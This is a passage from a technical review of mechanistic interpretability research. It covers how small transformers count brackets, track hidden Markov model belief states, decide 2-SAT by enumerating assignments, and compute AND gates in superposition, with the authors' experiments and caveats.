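*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a "stack-like depth counter" in a two-layer transformer with three bracket types, but part of the transformer's training was to output the depth.

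In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) also found a counter in a transformer trained on Python code. They forced most of its weights to be zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to trace, and studied how the model determines whether a list needs one closing square bracket or two. One attention head spreads its attention almost evenly and averages a signal that marks opening brackets. A later head responds only if this average is high enough. The first head is therefore essential to this trained network's computation even though its attention map is nearly featureless, much as in Wen's corollary.

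The explanation also predicted the model's mistakes. A long list dilutes the average, so the model closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. An unmatched opening bracket in a comment raises the average, so the model closed a flat list with two. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models average too.

Larger language models seem to have no single mechanism for closing brackets. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters on code such as `print(str(str(123`, which needs three closing brackets. All the models succeeded when the code needed one or two, but the GPT-2 models never succeeded when it needed four. The logit lens showed that many heads and neurons each independently promoted an answer, and most of the accurate ones were reliable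 for only one number of brackets.

In CodeLlama-7b, one head out of 1,024 was right almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96 percent. The best head attended mainly to the first function name, not to an unmatched bracket. All the prompts followed one template, so a cue like this may work only with that template. Strengthening the more reliable components raised the accuracy of some models from 0 to around 100 percent. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* reports that Pythia-1B chose the right closing bracket only 59.5 percent of the time on strings with four bracket types.

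## Hidden Markov models: probabilities over states instead of states

In the tasks so far, the input always determines the state. After 0110 the parity is 0, and after `({}` there is only one possible stack. A hidden Markov model is a machine that moves at random among finitely many states and emits a symbol at each step. An observer sees only the symbols, which may not determine the state, so the best the observer can do is assign a probability to each state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, or belief.

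The same problem arises for a network that predicts the next symbol of such a process. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) proposed that transformers solve it by tracking the ideal observer's beliefs.

### Updating a belief

Their main example is a process called Mess3, which has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits a letter, which matches its new state with probability 0.85 and is each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

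Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a machine in state $i$ emits symbol $x$ and moves to state $j$. For example, $T^{(A)}_{BA}$ is 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. If the observer gives state $i$ the probability $\eta_i$, the probability that the machine emits $x$ and ends up in state $j$ is $\sum_i \eta_i T^{(x)}_{ij}$. Once the observer has seen $x$, Bayes' rule divides this by the total probability of $x$:

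$$\eta'_j = \frac{\sum_i \eta_i T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_k \sum_i \eta_i T^{(x)}_{ik}}.$$

Before the first letter, each state has probability 1/3. If the machine then emits A, the three sums are 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. Dividing them by their total gives the belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

Suppose the next letter is B. The machine may have moved before emitting it, which changes the probabilities of the three states to 0.773, 0.114 and 0.114. Multiplying these by the chance that each state emits a B (0.075, 0.85 and 0.075) gives 0.058, 0.097 and 0.009. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.163, gives the new belief, (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Reading B and then A instead would give (0.59, 0.36, 0.05). The later letter counts for more because the machine has had less time to move since emitting it.

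The current belief and the next symbol determine the next belief, so an ideal observer is a deterministic machine like a semiautomaton, except that its states are beliefs and there can be infinitely many of them.

### Why three states can give infinitely many beliefs

For some hidden Markov models, an observer can reach only a few different beliefs. Shai and his co-authors give the example of a process that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who starts in the middle and sees 11 knows that the second 1 was the random bit, so the next symbol must be 0. From then on the observer always knows the state. Across all possible inputs, there are only seven beliefs, including the initial one.

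In this process, the current state and the emitted symbol determine the next state, as in a finite automaton. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021), in *Divergent Predictive States*, call such machines "unifilar". In Mess3, any letter can accompany any move, so it isn't unifilar, and an observer never becomes certain of the state. After one, two and three As in a row, the probability of state A is 0.85, 0.975 and 0.988. Each further A brings it closer to about 0.989 without reaching it, so strings of As alone give infinitely many beliefs. Jurgens and Crutchfield note that infinitely many beliefs are the normal case, as David Blackwell first showed in the 1950s.

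The fractal shape comes from applying the same few updates repeatedly. With two states, a belief is a single number p, the probability of one of them. Suppose one symbol changes p to p/3 and the other changes it to p/3 + 2/3. Starting from 1/2, one symbol gives 1/6 or 5/6, and two symbols give 1/18, 5/18, 13/18 or 17/18. After the first symbol, no belief falls between 1/3 and 2/3. After the second, the middle third of each remaining piece is empty too, and so on. The beliefs approach the Cantor set, which is a fractal. Jurgens and Crutchfield obtain this set from a two-state machine.

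With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. In Mess3, each letter shrinks the whole triangle and shifts it towards that letter's corner. The set of beliefs an observer can reach is therefore made up of three smaller, distorted copies of itself, each made up of three smaller copies.

### The fractal in the residual stream

Shai and his co-authors trained a four-layer transformer on strings from Mess3. It had one attention head per layer, a 64-dimensional residual stream, and a context window of ten letters. There are 88,572 possible strings of up to ten letters, and the researchers could calculate the exact belief for each one. They then took the residual stream after the last layer, a, and used linear regression to find the matrix W and vector c that brought Wa + c closest to the belief.

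The predicted points formed a slightly blurred version of the fractal. A regression could produce this shape from 64 dimensions by overfitting, so the researchers ran three checks. When they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data, it did about as well on the other 80 percent. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong strings, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fine structure was missing early in training and emerged gradually.

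These checks show that the match is real, but Mess3 is a poor test of whether the network represents beliefs or only its next prediction. If the observer's probability for state A is $\eta_A$, the next letter is A with probability 0.114 + 0.659$\eta_A$, and likewise for B and C. A plot of the ideal next-letter probabilities is therefore the same fractal at about two-thirds the size. Any network that predicts well must have these probabilities in some form by its last layer.

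In the process that repeats 0, 1, random bit, different beliefs can lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. After 01, an observer knows that the random bit comes next. After 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. Under both beliefs, the next symbol is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the probabilities for the symbol after it differ.

Shai and his co-authors ran their experiment on a process in which many different beliefs lead to the same next-symbol prediction. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then their XOR, and it has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs. The regression could not recover the beliefs from any single layer of the trained network, but it could from the activations of all the layers together. For pairs of beliefs, the distance between their next-symbol predictions explained only 31 percent of the variance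 in the distance between their representations in the network (R² = 0.31), so the network distinguishes between beliefs that lead to the same prediction.

This is better evidence for the theory than the fractal, but it has weaknesses. The regression used several times as many activations, and the researchers ran their checks on Mess3, not on this process. Shai and his co-authors also call the theory's implication for transformers "much less obvious" than for recurrent networks. A recurrent network that predicts optimally must carry the whole belief forward because it cannot go back to earlier symbols, whereas a transformer can reread its input. They suggest that the belief must be present somewhere across the transformer's layers at each position, which fits their result but is not proved.

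They also did not test whether the network updates its beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. In an earlier post with the same title, they acknowledge that they tested only whether the beliefs and their geometry are present.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule needs the previous belief to compute the next one, while an attention layer processes all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the closest thing to a belief update that one attention layer could compute. Attention adds up separate contributions from earlier positions, so each symbol can only make its own correction to the initial belief π:

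$$\text{belief after } d \text{ symbols} \approx \pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\big].$$

Here $P(S_d \mid z_s)$ is the belief about the current state of someone who has seen only the symbol at position s.

They trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 with different probabilities. In one version, the machine moves to each of the other states with probability x = 0.15 and emits the letter of its current state with probability 0.6. A single A raises the probability of state A from 0.33 to 0.6, a correction of 0.27. This correction shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x, here 0.55, with each further step, because the machine may have moved. For the string AB, adding the corrections for both letters to the starting probabilities gives (0.35, 0.53, 0.13) for states A, B and C, while the exact belief is (0.32, 0.51, 0.17).

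The approximation gets worse when the evidence is strong or repetitive. After a long run of As, the sum gives state A a probability of 0.93, but the exact belief levels off at 0.82. With the probabilities in Shai's version of Mess3, the sum for AB even gives state C a probability of −0.14.

The trained networks matched this account in detail. The vectors that attention copied from the three letters pointed towards the corners of a triangle. The attention weights hardly depended on which letters were in the string, and they fell with distance roughly as $(1-3x)^n$. After the attention step, the activations formed a fractal that matched the formula but looked different from the fractal of exact beliefs. The MLP then transformed it into the shape of the exact beliefs, though Piotrowski and his co-authors could not say precisely what function the MLP computes. The match was closest when states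 emitted their own letter with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6. The embeddings at the first two positions had the opposite sign to the prediction.

The theory also predicted when one attention head would not be enough. If x is 0.5, the machine changes state at every step. Evidence that it is in state A now is therefore evidence against state A at the next step and weaker evidence for it at the one after, so the correction is multiplied by −0.5 each time. A single head can't reproduce these alternating signs because attention weights can't be negative. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well, while networks with two heads succeeded by giving the heads opposite vectors and alternating between them. This result supports the theory more strongly than a resemblance between two pictures, because the prediction could easily have failed. The researchers did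 not patch activations to test the mechanism directly.

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, describe a similar network in different terms. They trained a one-layer, one-head transformer on another three-state process. Its attention went mostly to the last few symbols, and its output weights were almost identical to those of the best linear predictor that sees only the last eight symbols. They conclude that the network uses a finite window of recent symbols. This may be compatible with Piotrowski's account. In both descriptions, attention collects a separate contribution from each recent symbol, and with x = 0.15 a symbol eight places back keeps less than 1 percent of its influence.

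### What an untrained network already contains

If recent symbols largely determine the belief, a probe might be able to read the belief even from an untrained network. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* tested this by comparing trained and untrained networks on a process with four hidden states.

The process emits six symbols, and X used three versions of it with the same transitions but different observability, meaning how clearly a symbol reveals the state. The first state emits its most likely symbol 78 percent of the time in the easy version, 45 percent in the medium version and 24 percent in the hard version. X trained five two-layer transformers on each version, with a 64-dimensional residual stream and strings of 40 symbols. Every model came within 0.02 nats per symbol (nats are a unit of prediction error) of the best possible predictor on its validation data.

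X estimated the transition probabilities by sorting the activations at the end of the second layer into four clusters, one for each hidden state. The transition error compares these estimates with the true probabilities. X also trained a linear probe to read the exact belief from the same activations. Both errors are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which are zero for a perfect match.

| Observability | Transition error, trained | Transition error, untrained | Transition error, random labels | Belief error, trained | Belief error, untrained | Belief error, last four symbols only |
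|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training clearly reduced only the transition error in the medium version, and it did so for all five random starts. In the hard version, the trained networks did no better than random labels, and the untrained ones only slightly better. Performance declined in the same way with a second set of transition probabilities, where the trained networks had errors of 0.158, 0.324 and 0.466.

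The belief probes did no reliably better on trained networks than on untrained ones, and a probe given only the last four symbols matched or beat both. An untrained network has random weights, but it still passes on the current symbol and mixes in earlier ones, which for this process is enough for the probe to do about as well. Without these comparisons, the trained networks would have looked like a success, since the probe explained 92.5 percent of the variance in the beliefs in the easy version and 77.7 percent in the hard one. The errors in the hard version are small because the symbols carry so little information that the beliefs hardly change.

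X also intervened on the trained networks. Replacing an activation with one from a different cluster changed the prediction more than replacing it with one from the same cluster. The difference was 0.227 in the easy version, 0.072 in the medium one and 0.002 in the hard one. Moving an activation to the centre of a chosen cluster brought the prediction closer to what the corresponding state would emit. In the easy and medium versions, choosing the wrong cluster did not. These effects show that the clusters matter to the output, but X intervened after the last layer, where activations with similar predictions are likely to share a cluster anyway.

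### What this does to the belief-state claim

X's results show that a network need not have learned belief states for a probe to read them. They don't refute Shai's finding about Mess3, for three reasons. First, Shai and his co-authors compared different stages of training, and the fractal's fine structure was missing at first. Second, Mess3 depends more on older symbols, since its states last ten steps on average, while no state in X's main process has more than a 0.7 probability of staying the same from one step to the next. Third, a probe's average error mostly reflects whether it gets the rough position of each belief right, so an untrained network could score well and still miss the fractal's fine detail.

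The transition test addresses a different claim. If a network tracks beliefs, its activations should vary continuously, and we would expect four clusters only if the symbols usually revealed the state. Even in the easy version, an ideal observer who has to name the state before seeing its symbol is right only 55.7 percent of the time. The failure in the hard version is therefore evidence against a four-state machine inside the network, but it is what we would expect from a network that tracks beliefs. The finding about 36 beliefs in the XOR process is more vulnerable to X's objection, because a regression on all the layers of an untrained network might also recover some of them.

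### Changing a belief inside the network

A more direct test is to change the belief and see whether the predictions change accordingly. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) did this in *Pretty Linear Liars*, using the Mess3 network that Shai's team had trained. The same kind of regression recovered the beliefs almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of 0.00009, but shifting the activations along the directions it had found barely changed the predictions.

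The cause is a weakness of ordinary regression. If we describe the activations by uncorrelated directions, the weight that the regression gives to each one is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the belief}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n},$$

where n is the number of examples and λ is zero in ordinary regression. A direction in which the activations hardly vary can therefore get an enormous weight from a tiny correlation. In this network, a single direction with almost no variance held 91.5 percent of the probe's squared weight. Setting λ above zero, which statisticians call ridge regression, limits such weights.

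The best ridge probe read the beliefs about 40 times less accurately than the ordinary probe, but steering with it changed the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule predicts. The error in the steered predictions was 0.002, against 0.214 for the ordinary probe. The researchers chose λ based on this error, but they also found similar directions with a separate method that searches for causal effects and doesn't use how accurately beliefs can be read.

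So the Mess3 network does use directions that correspond to beliefs. But the fractal recovered from these directions was visibly distorted, which suggests that some of the precision of the near-perfect picture from ordinary regression comes from directions the network ignores. The experiment also can't separate beliefs from predictions, because it changed the activations just before the output, where only the next prediction matters, and in Mess3 the two carry the same information. A harder test would take two beliefs in the XOR process that give the same next prediction, swap them in an early layer, and check whether predictions at later positions change.

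Dai's team ran interventions on pretrained language models prompted with a long string from an unfamiliar hidden Markov model. In Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers, a probe could read the belief almost perfectly from the second layer onwards if it used enough dimensions. But in the first three layers, replacing the entire activation at the last position with one from another string did not shift the prediction towards that string's belief, at least for a process with noisy symbols and long-lasting states. The same replacement worked in later layers. In OLMo-2-1B, the belief was also readable, but the replacement failed altogether.

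An early failure doesn't mean that the model doesn't use the belief, since later layers can still collect the original symbols from other positions. Dai and her co-authors also replaced the intermediate results of simpler algorithms. Replacing those of a linear predictor based on the last four symbols had a stronger effect than replacing those of the other approximations they tried. They conclude that these models approximate the beliefs from a limited window rather than updating them step by step.

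### Several hidden variables at once

Text depends on more than one hidden variable, and the number of combinations to track grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional hidden state, into one stream of 432 different tokens. Nothing in a token showed that it stood for five separate symbols. A joint belief about all five processes varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only two each, or ten in total.

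The trained transformer had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream, in which about ten dimensions accounted for 95 percent of the variance. Larger models with room for the joint belief gave similar results. When the researchers made the processes slightly dependent on each other, so that separate beliefs lost some information, the networks still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions later. For independent processes, the output layer may favor separate beliefs. The probability of a token is then a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm, which the network has to output, is a sum of five terms. As in Mess3, each belief also corresponds exactly to a prediction about its own part of the next token.

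### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

All these processes generate artificial strings. In August 2026, Jerpelea's *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* described a way to test the theory on text closer to English. Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, generated 400,000 short documents. At each token, Jerpelea pushed the model's activations slightly in one of eight directions. The directions corresponded to eight unrelated features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into recognizable features.

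A hidden Markov model with eight states in a ring determined which direction to use. At each token it stayed in its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbours. Jerpelea knew these probabilities and could run Gemma under each of the eight directions, which made it possible to compute an ideal observer's exact belief at every token. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

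A ridge probe read the beliefs from this student with an R² of 0.49. The state to which the probe gave the highest probability was correct 57.7 percent of the time, against 76.2 percent for the ideal observer and 12.5 percent for a random guess. Probes could hardly read the beliefs from a control student trained on ordinary text from the same model, though they still guessed the state better than chance. A second control student trained on text with the same eight directions, but in which the state could jump to any of the other seven instead of just its neighbours. The probe's R² for this student was 0.41.

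Most of the R² of 0.49 therefore comes from recognizing the eight styles of text, which doesn't require knowing how the hidden variable moves. Only the remaining 0.08 could reflect the ring. Jerpelea checked whether it does by comparing the two students only on tokens before the first change of state, where knowing the possible moves gives no advantage. The students were indistinguishable there, as expected if the gap comes from the ring.

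Jerpelea also asked whether the network arranges the eight states in a ring. Their average activations formed a ring in the right order, but this could be an artefact. Shortly after a change of state, the activations may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this alone would pull neighbours together. Jerpelea removed this problem by using only tokens from before the first change. The ring then disappeared from the two main dimensions, but a circle in another plane still explained 38 percent of the variance between the averages. The true order fitted best out of the 2,520 possible ways to order eight states around a circle, while in both control students it ranked somewhere in the middle.

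Such a match is unlikely to be luck, because there are 2,520 possible orders. But it comes from one ring and one set of eight directions, and Jerpelea did not intervene on the student to test whether its predictions depend on the arrangement.

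## A transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied

A logical formula, unlike an automaton's input, does not have to be read in a fixed order, and very different algorithms can decide whether it has a solution. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on a problem of this kind, worked out which algorithm it uses, and proposed general rules for checking explanations of how a network works.

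### Two ways to solve 2-SAT

The problem is called 2-SAT. A formula is a list of clauses, each made of two literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. A clause is true if at least one of its literals is true. The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. This formula comes from the test set of Palumbo and colleagues (¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or"):

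$$(\lnot x_0 \lor \lnot x_1)\,(x_1 \lor \lnot x_4)\,(x_1 \lor x_2)\,(x_0 \lor x_3)\,(\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$$
$$(x_2 \lor \lnot x_4)\,(\lnot x_0 \lor \lnot x_3)\,(x_0 \lor x_2)\,(x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)\,(x_1 \lor x_4)$$

The obvious method is to try every assignment. Five variables have 32 assignments, and each makes at least one of these clauses false, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A formula with 50 variables would have about a quadrillion assignments.

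The textbook algorithm avoids this by reading clauses as implications. If x₁ ∨ x₄ is true and x₁ is false, then x₄ must be true. Here, if x₁ is true, then x₀ is false, so x₃ is true, so x₂ is false, so x₀ is true, so x₁ is false. If x₁ is false, then x₄ must be true, and so x₁ must be true. Both values of x₁ lead to their opposite, so no assignment works. A formula is unsatisfiable exactly when this happens for some variable, and checking for it takes time proportional to the formula's length. *The number of random 2-SAT solutions is asymptotically log-normal* (2024) calls this pattern of clauses a "bicycle". With three literals per clause, the problem becomes NP-complete and no efficient algorithm is known.

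Changing the eighth clause to x₀ ∨ ¬x₂ breaks the loop. The formula then has exactly one solution, written FTFTF, in which x₁ and x₃ are true and the other variables are false.

### From tokens to clauses

Palumbo and colleagues generated two million random formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, half of them satisfiable, and trained a transformer on 60 percent of the formulas. The transformer had two layers and roughly 400,000 parameters, with one attention head in the first layer and four in the second. It read each formula as a string ending in a colon, then predicted "s" for satisfiable or "u" for unsatisfiable. It classified 99.76 percent of new formulas correctly.

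In the first layer, the second literal of each clause attends mostly to itself and the literal before it, so its position holds the whole clause. The second layer attends mostly to these ten positions. Palumbo and colleagues calculated from the weights the least attention a clause could receive in any formula, and found that the second literal always attends mostly to its own clause, except in the first clause. There, the rest of the attention goes to the opening bracket, which carries no information.

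The second layer's attention maps are much less helpful. One head, for instance, attends more to negated literals, x₀ and x₃. Palumbo and colleagues warn against reading much into such patterns, because the computation makes sense only when we consider attention and the MLP together.

### Thirty-four neurons

The scores for "satisfiable" and "unsatisfiable" are almost exact negatives, so one number determines the answer. The second layer's attention always pushes this number towards "unsatisfiable", by less than 6 units. Only the MLP can make the answer "satisfiable". Of its 512 hidden neurons, 34 have a noticeable effect, and all 34 push the number towards "satisfiable".

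Most of these neurons respond strongly only if particular assignments solve the formula. A single neuron can check an assignment by looking for clauses that the assignment makes false. There are 40 possible clauses on two different variables (ignoring the order of the literals), and any given assignment makes ten of them false. If attention weights all ten clauses in the formula equally, a neuron could compute

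$$\text{ReLU}\!\left(b - w\,\frac{v}{10}\right),$$

where v is the number of clauses in the formula that the assignment makes false. With b = 2 and w = 30, the neuron outputs 2 if v is zero and nothing otherwise. Palumbo and colleagues give a construction of this type, with weights as large as necessary, to show that the architecture can evaluate assignments.

For FTFTF, one of the ten forbidden clauses is x₀ ∨ x₂. The original formula contains it, so neuron 150, the only one that Palumbo and colleagues associate with FTFTF, does not fire. Every other assignment also makes some clause false, so no other neuron fires and the answer remains "unsatisfiable". The altered formula contains none of the ten, so neuron 150 should fire and change the answer to "satisfiable".

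The trained neurons are less regular than this. Neuron 10 responds to three different assignments, and several neurons respond to the same one. For every neuron, Palumbo and colleagues could find a formula that the neuron's assignment solves but that doesn't activate the neuron enough. Some assignments reduce a neuron's activity when they solve the formula. The researchers therefore described each neuron in two ways. The first is a simple rule listing the assignments that activate it. By this rule, neuron 150 fires if FTFTF solves the formula. The second is a small decision tree, which can include exceptions. By its tree, neuron 150 fires if FTFTF solves the formula and TTFFF does not.

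The last step is approximately an OR. Each neuron has a weight of more than 2.9, so one neuron with an activation of about 2 can overcome the default alone. But activations are often lower, and then several neurons may have to fire together. Neuron 10, for example, averages about 1.5 on formulas that TFFFF solves.

### Rules for a valid explanation

Palumbo and colleagues treat an explanation as a program whose steps correspond to stages of the network. Here the steps are to list the clauses, evaluate the neurons' rules, and take the OR. To compare the program with the network, the researcher must supply one translation from activations to the program's symbols and another from symbols back to activations. For clauses, the first translation picks the possible clause whose typical vector is closest to the network's vector. For neurons, it checks whether the activation exceeds 0.5.

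An explanation then has to pass four tests, which Palumbo and colleagues call axioms:

- **Prefix equivalence:** if the program and the network both run from the input to a given stage, their states match.
- **Component equivalence:** if one step of the program starts from the network's actual state, its result matches the network's next state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** if the program replaces everything in the network up to a given stage, the network's final answer stays the same.
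- **Component replaceability:** if the program replaces only one stage of the network, the final answer stays the same.

Unlike the equivalence tests, which rely only on observation, the replaceability tests involve intervening on the network. Two further axioms would require the program to compile into a network with the same architecture or even the same weights, but Palumbo and colleagues leave these for future work.

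An explanation doesn't have to pass on every input. For each test, the table gives the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate.

| Stage | Prefix equivalence | Component equivalence | Prefix replaceability | Component replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the clauses | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evaluate neurons (decision trees) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
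| Evaluate neurons (simple rules) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Take the OR (decision trees) | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Take the OR (simple rules) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Testing whole prefixes matters because errors can accumulate even if each step looks accurate. When Palumbo and colleagues made the program replace 1 percent of the clauses with random ones, the component scores for the later stages stayed the same, but the failure rate for the final answer rose from 1.3 to 3.2 percent.

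They also applied the axioms to Nanda's explanation of modular addition, which had passed checks of individual components but not of prefixes. The explanation matched the network on every test input, but only when intermediate states counted as equal if they had the same effect on later stages. When they instead rounded the computed sines and cosines to one decimal place, it failed on essentially every input. The trigonometric explanation therefore gives the right answers but not the network's exact intermediate values.

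### How strong is the evidence for enumeration?

There is strong evidence that the first layer lists the clauses. Every clause in the test set could be recovered, though often without the order of its two literals, which makes no logical difference. Replacing the layer with a clean list changed 4.2 percent of answers, so the second layer also responds to details that the list leaves out.

The low failure rates for the final answer are weaker evidence than they look. Together, the simple rules cover all 32 assignments, so a program that applies them and takes the OR solves every formula correctly and disagrees with the network only when the network is wrong. The textbook algorithm would score equally well on this test, even though it never tries an assignment.

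The decision trees, by contrast, do not form a correct solver. For example, no tree fires for a formula whose only solution is TTTFT. This helps explain why the trees predict the neurons better than the simple rules do, but predict the answer worse.

The case for enumeration therefore depends on the neurons, where the fit is only moderate. The test is strict, because one wrong neuron out of 34 counts as a failure. But half the formulas are unsatisfiable, and for these both descriptions predict that no neuron fires, which is nearly always right. So almost all the failures must come from satisfiable formulas, where the decision trees get at least one neuron wrong about 35 percent of the time and the simple rules about 60 percent.

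Replacing the neurons' activations isn't conclusive either, because it mainly tests the OR that follows. That OR approximates the real output, which is a weighted sum. The program also had to set active neurons to 2, well above the 0.5 threshold for counting a neuron as active. Without this amplification, the replacement changed 24.9 percent of answers with the decision trees and 13.5 percent with the simple rules.

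It seems well established that different neurons detect different solutions and that detecting any solution pushes the network towards answering "satisfiable". The exact rule for each neuron is much less certain. Silencing the neurons associated with one assignment would test more directly whether the network enumerates assignments. If it does, it should then fail on formulas that only this assignment satisfies, and still succeed on most others.

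### A lookup that does not scale

The formula is an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR. The network converts this into an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each assignment, which is true if the assignment makes no clause false. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports a similar conversion in an MLP with one hidden layer, although that network learned a single fixed formula, received the truth values as input, and coded each feature across several neurons.

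Enumeration is practical here only because the formulas have at most five variables. Each additional variable doubles the number of assignments, so ten variables have 1,024 assignments, twice the number of hidden neurons. The network has learned a lookup over 32 cases rather than a general method for 2-SAT. By contrast, the solver in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (2026) has no parameters that depend on the number of variables, so one model can run on formulas of any size.

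The network may also have been too shallow for the textbook algorithm, which must check whether a chain of implications connects two literals. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied a related task, deciding which points in a graph are connected. Their simplified transformer starts with a matrix A that marks which points are neighbours. One attention layer can compute A³, which shows which points are within three steps of each other, and another layer extends this to nine. With nonnegative weights, L layers can handle distances of up to 3ᴸ and no more.

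The 2-SAT network uses its first layer to collect the clauses, which leaves one layer for everything else. According to Ye, one layer could follow chains of up to three steps, but the chain from x₁ to ¬x₁ in the example has five. The comparison is loose because Ye's graphs are undirected and Ye's network receives the connections as a ready-made matrix. Training deeper networks on formulas with more variables would show whether they switch to following implications.

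### Other networks trained on logic

Ye and colleagues found that transformers can learn to follow chains, but whether they do depends on the training data. A two-layer transformer trained on random graphs with 20 points was almost perfect on similar graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, it got almost none completely right. According to the theory, such failures occur because the transformer learns to guess from how many neighbours each point has. It learns this shortcut from training graphs with distances beyond its reach, because it has no other way to get them right. When the researchers removed those graphs from the training data, the transformer generalized to the separate chains.

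Two 2024 studies of multi-step logic also found transformers using methods other than enumeration. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that repeats a reasoning step up to a limit set by its depth, runs several such chains in parallel, and stores intermediate results at selected positions. *A Implies B* (2024) examines an attention-only transformer with three layers and three heads per layer, the smallest that solved its task perfectly. The task's problems contain two types of inference chain. The second layer signals which type the question concerns, and the third layer acts on that signal.

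Lookup appears again in a transformer trained on Boolean expressions, but for single gates instead of whole problems. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, built a one-layer network with 280 learnable parameters and applied it repeatedly. Each pass counts brackets to find the most deeply nested expressions, uses attention to add up the symbols inside each one, and uses an MLP to look up the result. For example, ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) becomes (1 AND 1), and then 1.

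This lookup scales because the table of gates stays the same size however long the expression is. Nine of ten training runs succeeded. Networks trained only on expressions one or two levels deep made no errors on test expressions from 3 to 30 levels deep. More conventional looped transformers scored between 50 and 61 percent at depth three, where guessing gives 50 percent. Ito and colleagues designed the bracket counting and the restrictions on attention into their network, so its success shows that training can fill in the rest of the algorithm, not that an ordinary transformer would discover it.

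Ito's task is also easier than satisfiability because the truth values are given. A transformer that has to search for them can avoid storing every assignment by writing out its intermediate steps. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) constructs one that writes out a partial assignment and backtracks when it reaches a dead end.

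## Many AND gates in one layer

Neuron 10 in the 2-SAT network responds to three different assignments. Interpretability researchers suspect that this kind of sharing is common, because large networks seem to use many more features than they have neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "x₃ is true". In superposition, a network stores or computes more features than it has neurons or dimensions, and the features interfere with each other somewhat.

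For example, three features can share a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. To read a feature, we project the activation onto its direction. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two negative ones. If the first two features are active together, their readings fall to 0.5 each. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are active at once.

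*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "superposition" only when feature directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each feature with limited error. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things does not establish superposition, because features with perpendicular directions can also be spread over the same neurons.

The plane in this example only stores features. To study how a network computes new ones, researchers have mostly looked at MLPs that compute AND gates, usually with one hidden layer.

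### From one AND to 4,950

If the inputs are 0 or 1, one ReLU neuron can compute AND:

$$x_1 \text{ AND } x_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The sum inside the ReLU is −1 when neither input is true, 0 when one is, and 1 when both are. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, a task they call universal AND. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take 4,950 neurons. Pairs can share neurons as long as each pair has its own weighted sum of the layer's neurons that gives the right answer to within a small error ε. They assumed that at most s inputs are true at once.

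In their construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs. Every possible connection exists with the same probability p and has weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1. A neuron therefore outputs the number of true inputs in its subset minus one, or 0 if none are true. To read off x₁ AND x₂, we average all the neurons that read both. The input to the ReLU in each of these neurons is

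$$\underbrace{x_1 + x_2 - 1}_{\text{the AND}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{other inputs in the subset}} x_j}_{\text{interference}}.$$

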